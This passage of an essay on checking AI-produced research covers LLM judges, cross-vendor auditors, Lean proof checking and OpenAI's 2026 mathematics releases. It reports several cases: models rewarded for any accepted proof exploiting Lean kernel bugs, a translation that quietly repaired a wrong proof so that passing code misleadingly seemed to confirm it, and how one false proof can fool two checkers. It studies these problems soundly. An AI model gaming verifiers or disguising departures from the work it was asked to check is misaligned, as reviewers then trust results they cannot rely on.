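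Voting can still help, as it did for the *SynthAVE* panel, which outperformed each of its members, but it can also hurt. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a person who looked into the disagreements could have recovered correct answers that were outvoted.

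### Whether models favour their own answers

Early studies found that models used as judges tend to prefer their own answers, but a strong model may do so because its answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated bias from quality using mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions with known answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics questions, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

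Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that most of the apparent self-preference in AI judges is favouritism. A question that a model got wrong is probably hard for it, so the model may judge answers to that question badly whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some favouritism remained. On one test of open-ended answers, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own inferior answer 22% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers by other models.

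If a judge model accepts a wrong answer because it cannot solve the question, hiding which model wrote the answer will not help, and neither will switching to another company's model that also cannot solve it. Switching models helps only where the two models fail on different questions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that this is often the case. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own work. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong solutions it accepted.

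Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models are better at checking the work of models from other families. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models share more mistakes, because a stronger checker makes fewer mistakes in total, even if more of those that remain are shared. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) likewise cites evidence that a reviewer's capability matters as much as its independence.

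Telling the checking model to attack the work can also help. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, one of which Koren thinks a single model would have left in the paper. The evidence comes from one problem and one pair of models, and Koren describes the surviving mathematics as unverified.

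### CrossAudit: a checker from another vendor

The most detailed test of such an arrangement is *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher. It studies CrossAudit, a system with two rules. The model that checks the work must come from a different vendor than the model that wrote it, and ordinary code must verify whatever it can. The code runs first and looks for faults such as missing input files, missing units and numbers that do not match their stated source. The checking model, which Dong calls an auditor although it does a verifier's job, then reads the work and grades each problem it finds as a blocker or as advice. A failed code check blocks the work regardless of the model's findings. If the code checks pass but the model reports a blocker, the work is either blocked or sent to a person, depending on the settings.

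Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions for 540 problems, twice each, and saw only some of the tests for each problem. Functions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and functions that passed both counted as correct, so these labels did not depend on any model's opinion. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then read all 110 defective functions and 150 of the 910 correct ones eight times each, with access to the problem description and the visible tests but not the hidden ones. Dong counted a function as flagged if any reading produced a blocker.

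One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight readings caught 30.0% (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%). If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught about 60%, so the later readings mostly missed what the earlier ones had missed. Eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Twenty readings by three models caught 48.2% of the defects but flagged 36.0% of the correct functions.

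These defects were harder to find than most because the visible tests had already missed them. Even so, a clean result from such a checker adds little evidence that a function is correct. Of the 1,020 functions that passed the visible tests, 10.8% were defective. At the measured rates, eight readings would flag 33 of the defective functions and about 146 of the correct ones. Of the functions left unflagged, 9.2% would still be defective.

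Flaws in the tests may explain some of the misses. Two AI raters examined 57 defective functions that none of those twenty readings had flagged, and for 44 of them, both judged that the problem description did not determine the answer the hidden test expected. Dong also tried adding a sentence telling the checker to look for what the visible tests do not cover. With that sentence, eight readings caught 67 of the 110 defects instead of 33, but they flagged 36.7% of the correct functions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI-written referee reports, where one sentence asking for verification roughly doubled the share of planted errors that two models found.

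Dong also tried a checker from the same company as the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the writer, caught only 4 of the 110 defects in eight readings, where GPT-5.6 Terra caught 33. This looks like strong evidence for using another vendor, but other things changed along with the vendor:

- Sonnet graded fewer of its findings as blockers. It flagged only 3.3% of the correct functions, and when Dong counted every finding, whether blocker or advice, the order reversed. Sonnet then caught 59.1% of the defects and Terra 34.5%, though Sonnet also flagged more correct code (34.0% against 19.3%).
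- The system ran Sonnet at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Its eight readings were therefore nearly identical, and rereading gained it 3.0 points where it gained Terra 19.3.
- Sonnet and Terra are different models and may differ in skill, whoever wrote the code.

An experiment to isolate the vendor's effect would have models from both companies write code and each company's model check both sets, with the same sampling settings and false-alarm rate for both checkers. If each checker then did worse on its own company's code, the shared vendor would be the likely cause. Dong used only one model to write the code, so the data cannot show whether this happens.

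### Code checks and model checks on scientific work

CrossAudit's other rule, that code should verify whatever it can, has better support. Dong turned 74 correct programs from a scientific benchmark into small packages, each containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report that cited a source for every number. Each package had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the log, results and report disagreed somewhere, and in the other 25, Dong had written the same wrong value into all three.

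The code that traces each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages but none of the 25 consistently wrong ones, because every number in those matched its source. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. Usually it worked out the answer from the program, for example getting 1 where the report had 1,000. Of the 74 clean packages, the code flagged none and the model flagged 12.

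The model's 23 catches are less impressive given that rerunning the programs caught 70 of the 74 faults. Having a model read the code would be most useful when a rerun takes too much computation, but a model is also least likely to get those calculations right by reading the code. The model's record on the 49 inconsistent packages is not separate evidence, because its prompt included the code's findings.

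The study of data is a cleaner test of combining a program with a model. Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows from four tables of physical measurements and put one of seven kinds of fault into each of 140 samples. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty samples, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Of the 140 clean samples, the program flagged none and the model flagged 4. Most of the faults that only the model caught were mixed units or swapped columns, and detecting these takes some understanding of what the numbers mean. In one sample, the model identified an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. But it missed every case of duplicated rows or shuffled outcomes, while the program caught all the duplicates.

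If the two checks had missed faults independently, together they would have caught about 114 of the 140. They caught 112, and the correlation between their misses works out to about 0.07, compared with average correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 for the AI judges in the studies above. The 0.07 depends on the mix of faults, because Dong planted 20 of each kind, and both checks would have failed on a set containing only shuffled outcomes. Still, the low correlation is a good reason to spend money on a different kind of check before a second model.

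On scientific code, the wording of the task had a large effect. The benchmark divides research problems into steps, and the checker read code for one step at a time, without tests. When the task description opened with the whole problem, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, in some cases because one step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the description to ask for only the single step and marked the rest as context. With the same programs, the checker flagged 72.8% of the defective ones and 36.0% of the correct ones. Some of the labels marking programs as correct or defective are doubtful, because other researchers have found tests in this benchmark that reject correct solutions.

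The project also shows how AI checking can fail. An AI agent, Claude, designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated anything. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report, although it was also one of the models being tested. In one study, the checker read the wrong programs in 384 readings. The automatic safeguards missed the mistake because they only checked that every condition used the same program, which was true. The agent found it by chance while reading a rating sheet. Dong registered the main studies in advance and reports the hypotheses that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the artefacts were small and the faults in the results and data were planted, so the percentages may not apply to real research.

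### Testing a checking model on known cases

A checker's error rates vary so much with the task and the instructions that anyone who wants to rely on it has to measure them. The simplest method is to add cases already known to be good or bad to the work being checked and count the checker's mistakes on them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) gives a protocol for this, modelled on how chemists calibrate an instrument with a sample of known composition.

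The tester starts with a case whose answer she has verified, then makes copies that each change one fact. She gives the model each version, including the original, in a fresh conversation with three messages. She first asks for a routine evaluation. She then applies social pressure without evidence, saying that a teaching assistant has looked at the results and thinks something is wrong. Finally, she asks the model to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible. The altered copies show how many faults the model misses, and the original shows whether it invents faults or gives up a correct answer under pressure.

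Lavinda tried this on ChatGPT with a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid. The model found three of the five planted faults at the first message and all five at the second. One of the two it missed at first was a volume of 2.75 litres in place of 2.75 millilitres. It had used the volume in litres, so it treated a different ingredient as the one that ran out first and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. At the second message it identified the unit error but kept the 51.2%, although the correct yield for 2.75 millilitres is 55.5%. A tester should therefore score finding a fault separately from repairing it. On the good case, the model kept its correct yield but called the melting point "almost too good", though nothing in the data supported that doubt.

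This pilot illustrates the method but provides little evidence about the model. It consists of six conversations about one experiment, graded by one person who knew the answers. The second message combines the teaching assistant's authority with a plain request to look again, so nobody can tell which one helped. Even a model that finds five faults out of five could miss up to 45% of such faults in the long run, at 95% confidence.

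Dong read the model's 12 flags on supposedly clean packages and found that 8 were correct, because the packages contained real mistakes that Dong had not noticed. A tester who does not read such flags may count her own errors as the checker's false alarms. Planted faults can also be too easy to catch. The same checker flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted bugs but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. The two sets used different problems, which may explain part of the gap, but testing only with planted faults could make a checker look much better than it is.

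The test cases should also come from the proposer whose work the model will check. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and judged model, because a judge is more lenient towards models that share its mistakes. Laboratories that use several judges can estimate each judge's accuracy and the errors the judges share from a small set of trusted examples, as Hossain and colleagues do.

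### When a weak verifier still helps

A checker that is neither accurate nor independent can still be useful if its error rates are known. If a laboratory has measured how often a checker accepts false claims from a particular proposer, that rate already includes the mistakes the two models share. The laboratory would need to know how correlated the models' errors are only if it wanted to combine several checkers or apply the rate to a proposer it has not tested.

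Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of checking as *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For the short functions, GPT-5.6 Terra's eight readings would raise the correct share from 89.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 1.6 points. The combined checks on data had a gain of 33 points, since half of the samples were clean to begin with and 136 of the 164 that passed both checks were clean. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of fact. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it.

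The weaker checker is more useful than even the gain of 1.6 points suggests, because reviewers can use its flags to decide which functions to check. A reviewer with time to check 100 functions would find about 11 defective ones by picking at random, and about 18 by picking from those the checker flagged.

Known error rates also make it possible to estimate how many claims in a pile are bad without knowing which ones. If the checker flags a share *s* of defective items and a share *f* of correct ones, and it flags a share *q* of the whole pile, then

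share defective = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Using Dong's rates of 30% and 16%, if the checker flags 18.8% of the items in a batch, about 20% of the batch is estimated to be defective. This estimate is sensitive to errors in *f*, for which Dong's 95% interval runs from 10.1% to 22.3%. If *f* were 10.1%, the estimate for the same batch would be 44%, and if *f* were 20%, the formula would give a negative number. A laboratory would need about 1,300 items known to be correct to estimate *f* to within two percentage points.

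## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to human readers

Every AI checker described so far accepts some false claims. Mathematicians use a far stricter verifier called a *proof checker*, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. AI companies now publish Lean code with many of their mathematical results. Human readers still have to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians were asking about, because even a perfect checker confirms only that the statement has been proved.

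### How Lean checks a proof

A claim goes through five steps on its way to a checked proof.

1. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement in Lean's language. Every term in it needs a definition, which comes either from Mathlib, a large library that mathematicians maintain together, or from the author's own file.
2. A person, a language model or a search program writes a proof. Most authors write short instructions, such as "simplify both sides", and a large program called the elaborator expands them into a complete proof that spells out every step.
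3. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the complete proof. If a step derives B from "A" and "A implies B", for example, the kernel confirms that the proof contains both and that the two As match. It rejects the whole proof if a single step fails.
4. Lean lists the axioms, which are the statements that the proof assumes without proving them. An author can add any axiom, including the theorem itself, so readers have to look at this list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. Steps that the author left unproved also show up here.
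5. Anyone can export the complete proof and run it through a different kernel written by other people, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out.

Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The elaborator is large and has bugs, but these do little harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proofs they produce.

A proposer could still announce one theorem and prove another. To prevent this, someone the reader trusts can write a *challenge file* containing the theorem statement with the proof left blank. A tool called Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms. Rute (2025) called for such files for many open problems in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, because outsiders and AI systems were starting to offer Lean code as evidence that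 they had solved them.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Kernels can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar found one that let Lean's official kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have that fault but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could pass both. In its release notes of 28 July, Lean (2026) announced a repair to the official kernel and advised users to install the latest version of nanoda, which fixed the other fault.

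Separately written proof checkers can both accept the same invalid proof even if they have no fault in common. Someone who searches for such a proof needs only one fault in each checker, however rarely ordinary proofs would trigger those faults. The formula for two verifiers with independent errors gives this joint failure almost no chance of happening, but it applies only to accidental mistakes.

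An AI system may carry out such a search without anyone intending it, because developers can train it by rewarding any proof Lean accepts. In 2025, a Lean user noticed that some of the proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid and had passed only because of a bug in an old version of Lean. A participant in the discussion that Rute started recalled that the list of axioms would have exposed the invalid proofs.

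Every additional checker makes the search harder. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test that runs proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it covered 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program, and 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine of the other checkers each accepted between one and six invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof. The arena can only test for faults that somebody has thought of, so a perfect score does not rule out another surprise like the one in July.

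### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mistakes in formal statements are much more common than faults in the kernel, and no kernel can detect them. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Here are two attempts to state it in Lean:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
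```

The first line states the twin prime conjecture, which is that for every whole number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. The second line differs by one symbol. It means that for every N there is a number p such that, *if* p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = 0 proves this, because zero is never larger than N, and in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Lean will correctly accept this one-line proof, but it doesn't show anything about twin primes.

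Careful projects make subtler mistakes of this kind. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18, or about 74%, of space. Thomas Hales led Flyspeck, the project that proved it formally. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, cite Scharf's 2017 observation about Hales's result. The result bounds the density inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* may differ from one arrangement to the next, but the intended statement has a single *c* for all arrangements. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant". The difference matters little here, because *c*/*r* still shrinks to zero for each arrangement as the ball grows, so no arrangement can exceed 74% in the limit. However, the weaker version gives no common bound on how quickly the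 excess disappears.

Kallel and El Louadi separate three properties that people conflate when they call a proof verified. *Derivational validity* means that the statement follows from the axioms by correct steps, and the kernel checks this. *Faithfulness* means that the formal statement, including its definitions, matches the informal question. Judging it takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. *Significance* means that the result is new and worth knowing. Lean can certify a result that has no significance, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gave the Simons Foundation the example of 17 plus 18 equals 35.

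### Fetzer's argument and the replies to it

Faithfulness remains a concern because a program cannot check it. The philosopher James Fetzer gave a reason for this in 1988, writing about computer programs. A proof can show that a program, treated as a mathematical object, meets its specification, but it cannot show that a physical machine will behave that way, because the link between the object and the machine is not a mathematical relation.

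Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics as follows. Suppose someone wants a formal proof that the statement S faithfully expresses the informal question Q. A proof checker can only compare formal objects, so Q first needs a formal version, S′. Someone then has to establish that S′ faithfully expresses Q, which is the original problem again. The regress ends only when somebody judges, without a proof, that some formal statement faithfully expresses Q.

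Fetzer's argument looks sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular theorem is hard to translate. Fetzer's argument shows only that a final judgment is necessary, not that it must be unreliable or laborious. Mathematicians have three main ways to make that judgment easier.

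One way to make formal statements easier to check is to share definitions. If a statement uses Mathlib's definition of a prime, its reader can rely on the many people who have examined that definition and used it in other proofs. But research often needs terms that Mathlib does not define. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, rated the main theorems of 207 recent papers from a leading journal by how hard they would be to state in Lean. Over ten months, the team stated the main results of 50 papers. They covered 36 of the 40 easiest papers but none of the 74 in the two hardest groups.

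Another is to prove *test lemmas*, small facts that should hold if a definition is right. The author of a new definition of "prime" could prove that 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it and that 1 and 4 do not. Such tests are good at exposing mistakes in extreme cases. While checking one paper, Browning and colleagues found an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a whole number. If that number is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the theorem puts an upper bound of zero on a positive quantity. The paper had left out the assumption that the number is at least 2. But a definition that passes all its tests can still be wrong in a case that nobody tested.

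The third is to have several people formalise the same claim separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. A misreading then goes undetected only if everyone makes it. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tried this on pairs of AI-written translations of textbook statements and proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 that expressed the statement differently. A limited search for proofs left the other 70 undecided. Even when two versions are equivalent, their translators may share a misreading, as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes.

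None of these methods ends the regress, but each makes the result depend less on one person's reading. When two statements are equivalent, readers need to judge the meaning of only one, and they need to judge a shared definition only once for the thousands of theorems that use it.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The 50 formal statements by Browning and colleagues are a good test of how well human readers catch mistakes, because the team included experienced Lean users and reviewed every statement in depth. The team then had AI models (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) audit them. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements and missing assumptions, mostly trivial, in 7 of the original papers. The team fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since. Less controlled collections also need many corrections. Contributors to FormalConjectures,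 a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 by October 2026.

Browning and colleagues' audit counts against Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion, drawn from Fetzer's argument, that only a human expert can judge faithfulness. A language model that compares a paper with Lean code makes an informal judgment, as a person does, and in those 11 cases the models found what the human reviewers had missed. People then examined each finding, which is probably the best arrangement while both models and people make mistakes.

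AI translators are also improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues gave several systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the translations as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap consisted of real errors. An AI judge also rejected 54 compiling translations from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review by two AI models found real errors in only 4. In nine cases, the judge had given different grades to statements that Lean proved equivalent. Textbook statements mostly use standard terms, so these results may not carry over to research that introduces new ones.

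Toolmakers have started to build some independence into checks of whether Lean code states the intended theorem. *Faithfulness Judge*, a component of the system in *Beyond the Library* (2026), removes comments from the code so that they cannot bias the verdict. One model then translates the code back into English without seeing the original theorem, and the system also checks the code against the theorem directly. It runs each kind of check on different models. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that uses ordinary code to find Lean statements that might match each theorem in a paper and to check whether their proofs are complete, so a language model only has to judge whether the meanings match. Both approaches still depend on models that may make the same errors.

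### OpenAI's results of May and August 2026

Two OpenAI announcements show that mathematicians' response to an AI proof can depend on who has read it. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements that exceed this expected maximum by a factor that grows as a power of *n*.

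Kallel and El Louadi report that on the same day, the mathematicians Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published what they called a "digested, human-verified version" of the argument. They traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory and group theory. Sawin later worked out an explicit constant, and Gowers said he would recommend the result to a leading journal. The result entered the literature without a certificate from a proof checker.

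On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that models process) in total. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof for each result. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

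Judged by derivational validity alone, the August release was excellent. The Lean proofs have no unproved steps and use only the three standard axioms, and OpenAI included settings for running Comparator with a second kernel. It also put the formal statements in separate files, so that a reader could examine them without wading through the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured both parts:

| | August release |
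|---|---|
| Size of the proofs | 20.6 MB |
| Size of the statements | 55.6 KB |
| Theorem statements | 38 |
| Terms defined locally for those statements | 218 |
| Recorded review status | "agent-reviewed" |

A human reader therefore has to examine only about 1/379 as much text as the kernel does. The 218 local definitions make that text much harder to judge, because the authors defined terms themselves instead of taking them from Mathlib. For a theorem about the difficulty of a computational problem, they defined their own Turing machines. A specialist has to compare each definition with the term's standard meaning. The label "agent-reviewed" means that an AI agent did the recorded review, though people may also have read the statements without recording it.

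Kallel and El Louadi attribute the difference in reception to the supply of qualified readers. Five experts had worked through the May result, while OpenAI recorded no expert review of the August statements. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two releases from one company. Comparing their speed is also not quite fair, because the five mathematicians published their version on the day the May result was announced and must have had the argument beforehand. No comparable group had prepared for the August results, which covered several specialised fields.

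### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results led to a public dispute about what OpenAI had formalised. A *group* is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Mathematicians can construct from any group a larger object called its von Neumann algebra, which often loses much of the information about the group. Alain Connes conjectured that no information is lost for certain infinite groups, so two such groups with the same algebra must be the same group. OpenAI's model produced an infinite family of different groups that all have the same algebra.

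Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups fail the *infinite conjugacy class condition*, one of the two properties that Connes's conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others pointed out an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-written, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. As of 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi could find no qualified specialist who had publicly read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

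Kallel and El Louadi read the formal statement closely enough to correct one misunderstanding. The statement explicitly includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If the kernel is right, the groups in the Lean proof satisfy the condition. A critic would have to show that some other definition in the statement is wrong, or that the groups in the Lean proof are not the ones in the paper.

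In their view, reading the statement alone cannot settle such a dispute, because the doubt concerns how the proof constructs its groups. This seems too pessimistic, because the theorem asserts that groups of a certain kind exist, and if its definitions are right, a valid proof refutes the conjecture however it builds the groups. A specialist could therefore settle the main question by confirming the 22 local definitions. The definition of the second required property, *property (T)*, does need an expert's attention. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition considers only spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi do not call this a mistake, but a specialist would have to confirm that it makes no difference.

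*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that a mathematician named Zhou independently constructed a pair of groups that refutes Connes's conjecture. As of September 2026, OpenAI's proof was therefore no longer the only one showing that the conjecture is false, but nobody had independently reproduced the stronger result about an infinite family. Zhou used GPT-5.6 Sol, so an OpenAI model contributed to both proofs, which makes them less independent than two proofs by unconnected people.

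### What the human audit found

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten August results, collected by a project they organised. They report that no confirmed substantive error remains in any principal result. The assessments vary greatly in depth, and three of the results received only one each.

The most serious remaining reservation concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. Neither reviewer found an error, but one thought the written proof skipped too much of the analysis for anyone to verify it fully and asked for major revision. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification. The result also has a Lean proof, so if the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the doubt is more about the written argument than about whether the theorem is true.

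A reviewer's objection to a different result turned out to be mistaken. The paper stated a condition on the probability of *failure*, marked by a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. The reviewer found a real problem with the altered formula and withdrew the objection after seeing the original page. Human review therefore has a faithfulness problem too, since a reviewer can correctly refute a statement that the paper never made.

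Later research can be better evidence than a review. One of OpenAI's August theorems concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. According to the theorem, even finding a grid point within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the shortest distance is computationally hard, where *n* is the dimension of the grid. Song claims in a later preprint that the problem is hard for any factor below *n*^(1/8). Hardness for a larger factor implies hardness for a smaller one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both define the problem in the same way. Other mathematicians have used OpenAI's construction of a new type of group to build further examples, which would be difficult if the construction did not work.

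The audit is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews they summarise, AI helped to write their article, and some reviews may also have relied on AI. The eighteen documents may come from fewer than eighteen reviewers. Only some assessments compared the papers with the formal statements, and the kernel cannot check whether the two match.

Neither checking a proof in Lean nor searching it for errors shows who deserves credit. Reviewers of one result, about how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent, thought it highly likely to be correct but wanted a clearer account of which techniques were new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports a stronger complaint, that OpenAI had not met the academic standards expected of human researchers. The company replied that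 it was meeting those standards and would make small updates to the paper.

### A Lean proof that does not match the paper

A faithful formal statement with a valid proof establishes the theorem. It does not establish that the proof printed in the accompanying paper is correct, because the two arguments may differ. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a polynomial:

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

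The polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. ChatGPT was given a wrong proof of this theorem and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is incorrect because at *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned valid Lean code based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was right.

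This happens because an AI agent that translates proofs typically keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains an error, the agent can succeed only by departing from that argument. The repair is useful for checking whether the theorem is true, but misleading about whether the paper is sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. On 8 September 2026, the company announced that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its source, while the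 closest Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean version use different bounds and reach them by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to build on the work, because anyone who uses the paper's four-derivative bound elsewhere is relying on a result that the Lean code does not contain.

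### The October 2026 release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and released the results it considered significant enough. About 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure of about 42% for the main results alone, taken from the release's repository. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs might be wrong.

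The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, claims, assumptions and one outdated citation.

It is not publicly known whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. Neither Fakti nor Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports whether they did. They probably did not have complete ones for their main results, because a valid Lean proof of a faithful statement would have given OpenAI a correct argument to replace the faulty one, as happened with the polynomial. Lean would also have stopped the error from spreading, because it rejects any proof that relies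 on a lemma with a broken proof.

The mathematician Alex Townsend thinks that OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have concentrated on the statements of those results without checking the derivations. Instead, they had to find the verified results among the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, found seven relevant, and told New Scientist that only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the release to turn out to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked, which make up more than half of the total.

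## What an explicit certification rule contains

A proof checker applies a rule that anyone can read. For most other scientific claims, somebody has to write the rule first. The laboratory in the invented example wrote a one-sentence rule that set a threshold for accepting the company's claim. That rule leaves several decisions open, and the laboratory could make them after seeing the scores.

### Seven parts of a rule

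*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) proposes a test for choosing the requirements that AI-assisted publications should meet. A requirement qualifies only if omitting it would leave a specific failure possible, and only if an outsider could observe a violation. By the same test, the laboratory's rule needs seven parts:

1. *The claim and its scope.* On one named image-recognition test, with equal computing time, the new method lowers the average error from about 20% to about 19%. The certificate covers no other test.
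2. *Admissible evidence.* The laboratory trains ten models with each method. Every run counts, except that the laboratory repeats a run that crashes.
3. *Test and threshold.* As in the original rule, the observed difference must be at least 0.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval must exclude zero.
4. *Choices fixed in advance.* Before training starts, the laboratory records the number of runs, the settings for both methods and the analysis.
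5. *Who decides.* A named statistician with no stake in the method applies the rule.
6. *Possible verdicts.* The statistician returns "accept" if the difference meets the threshold, "reject" if the whole interval lies below 0.8, and "inconclusive" otherwise.
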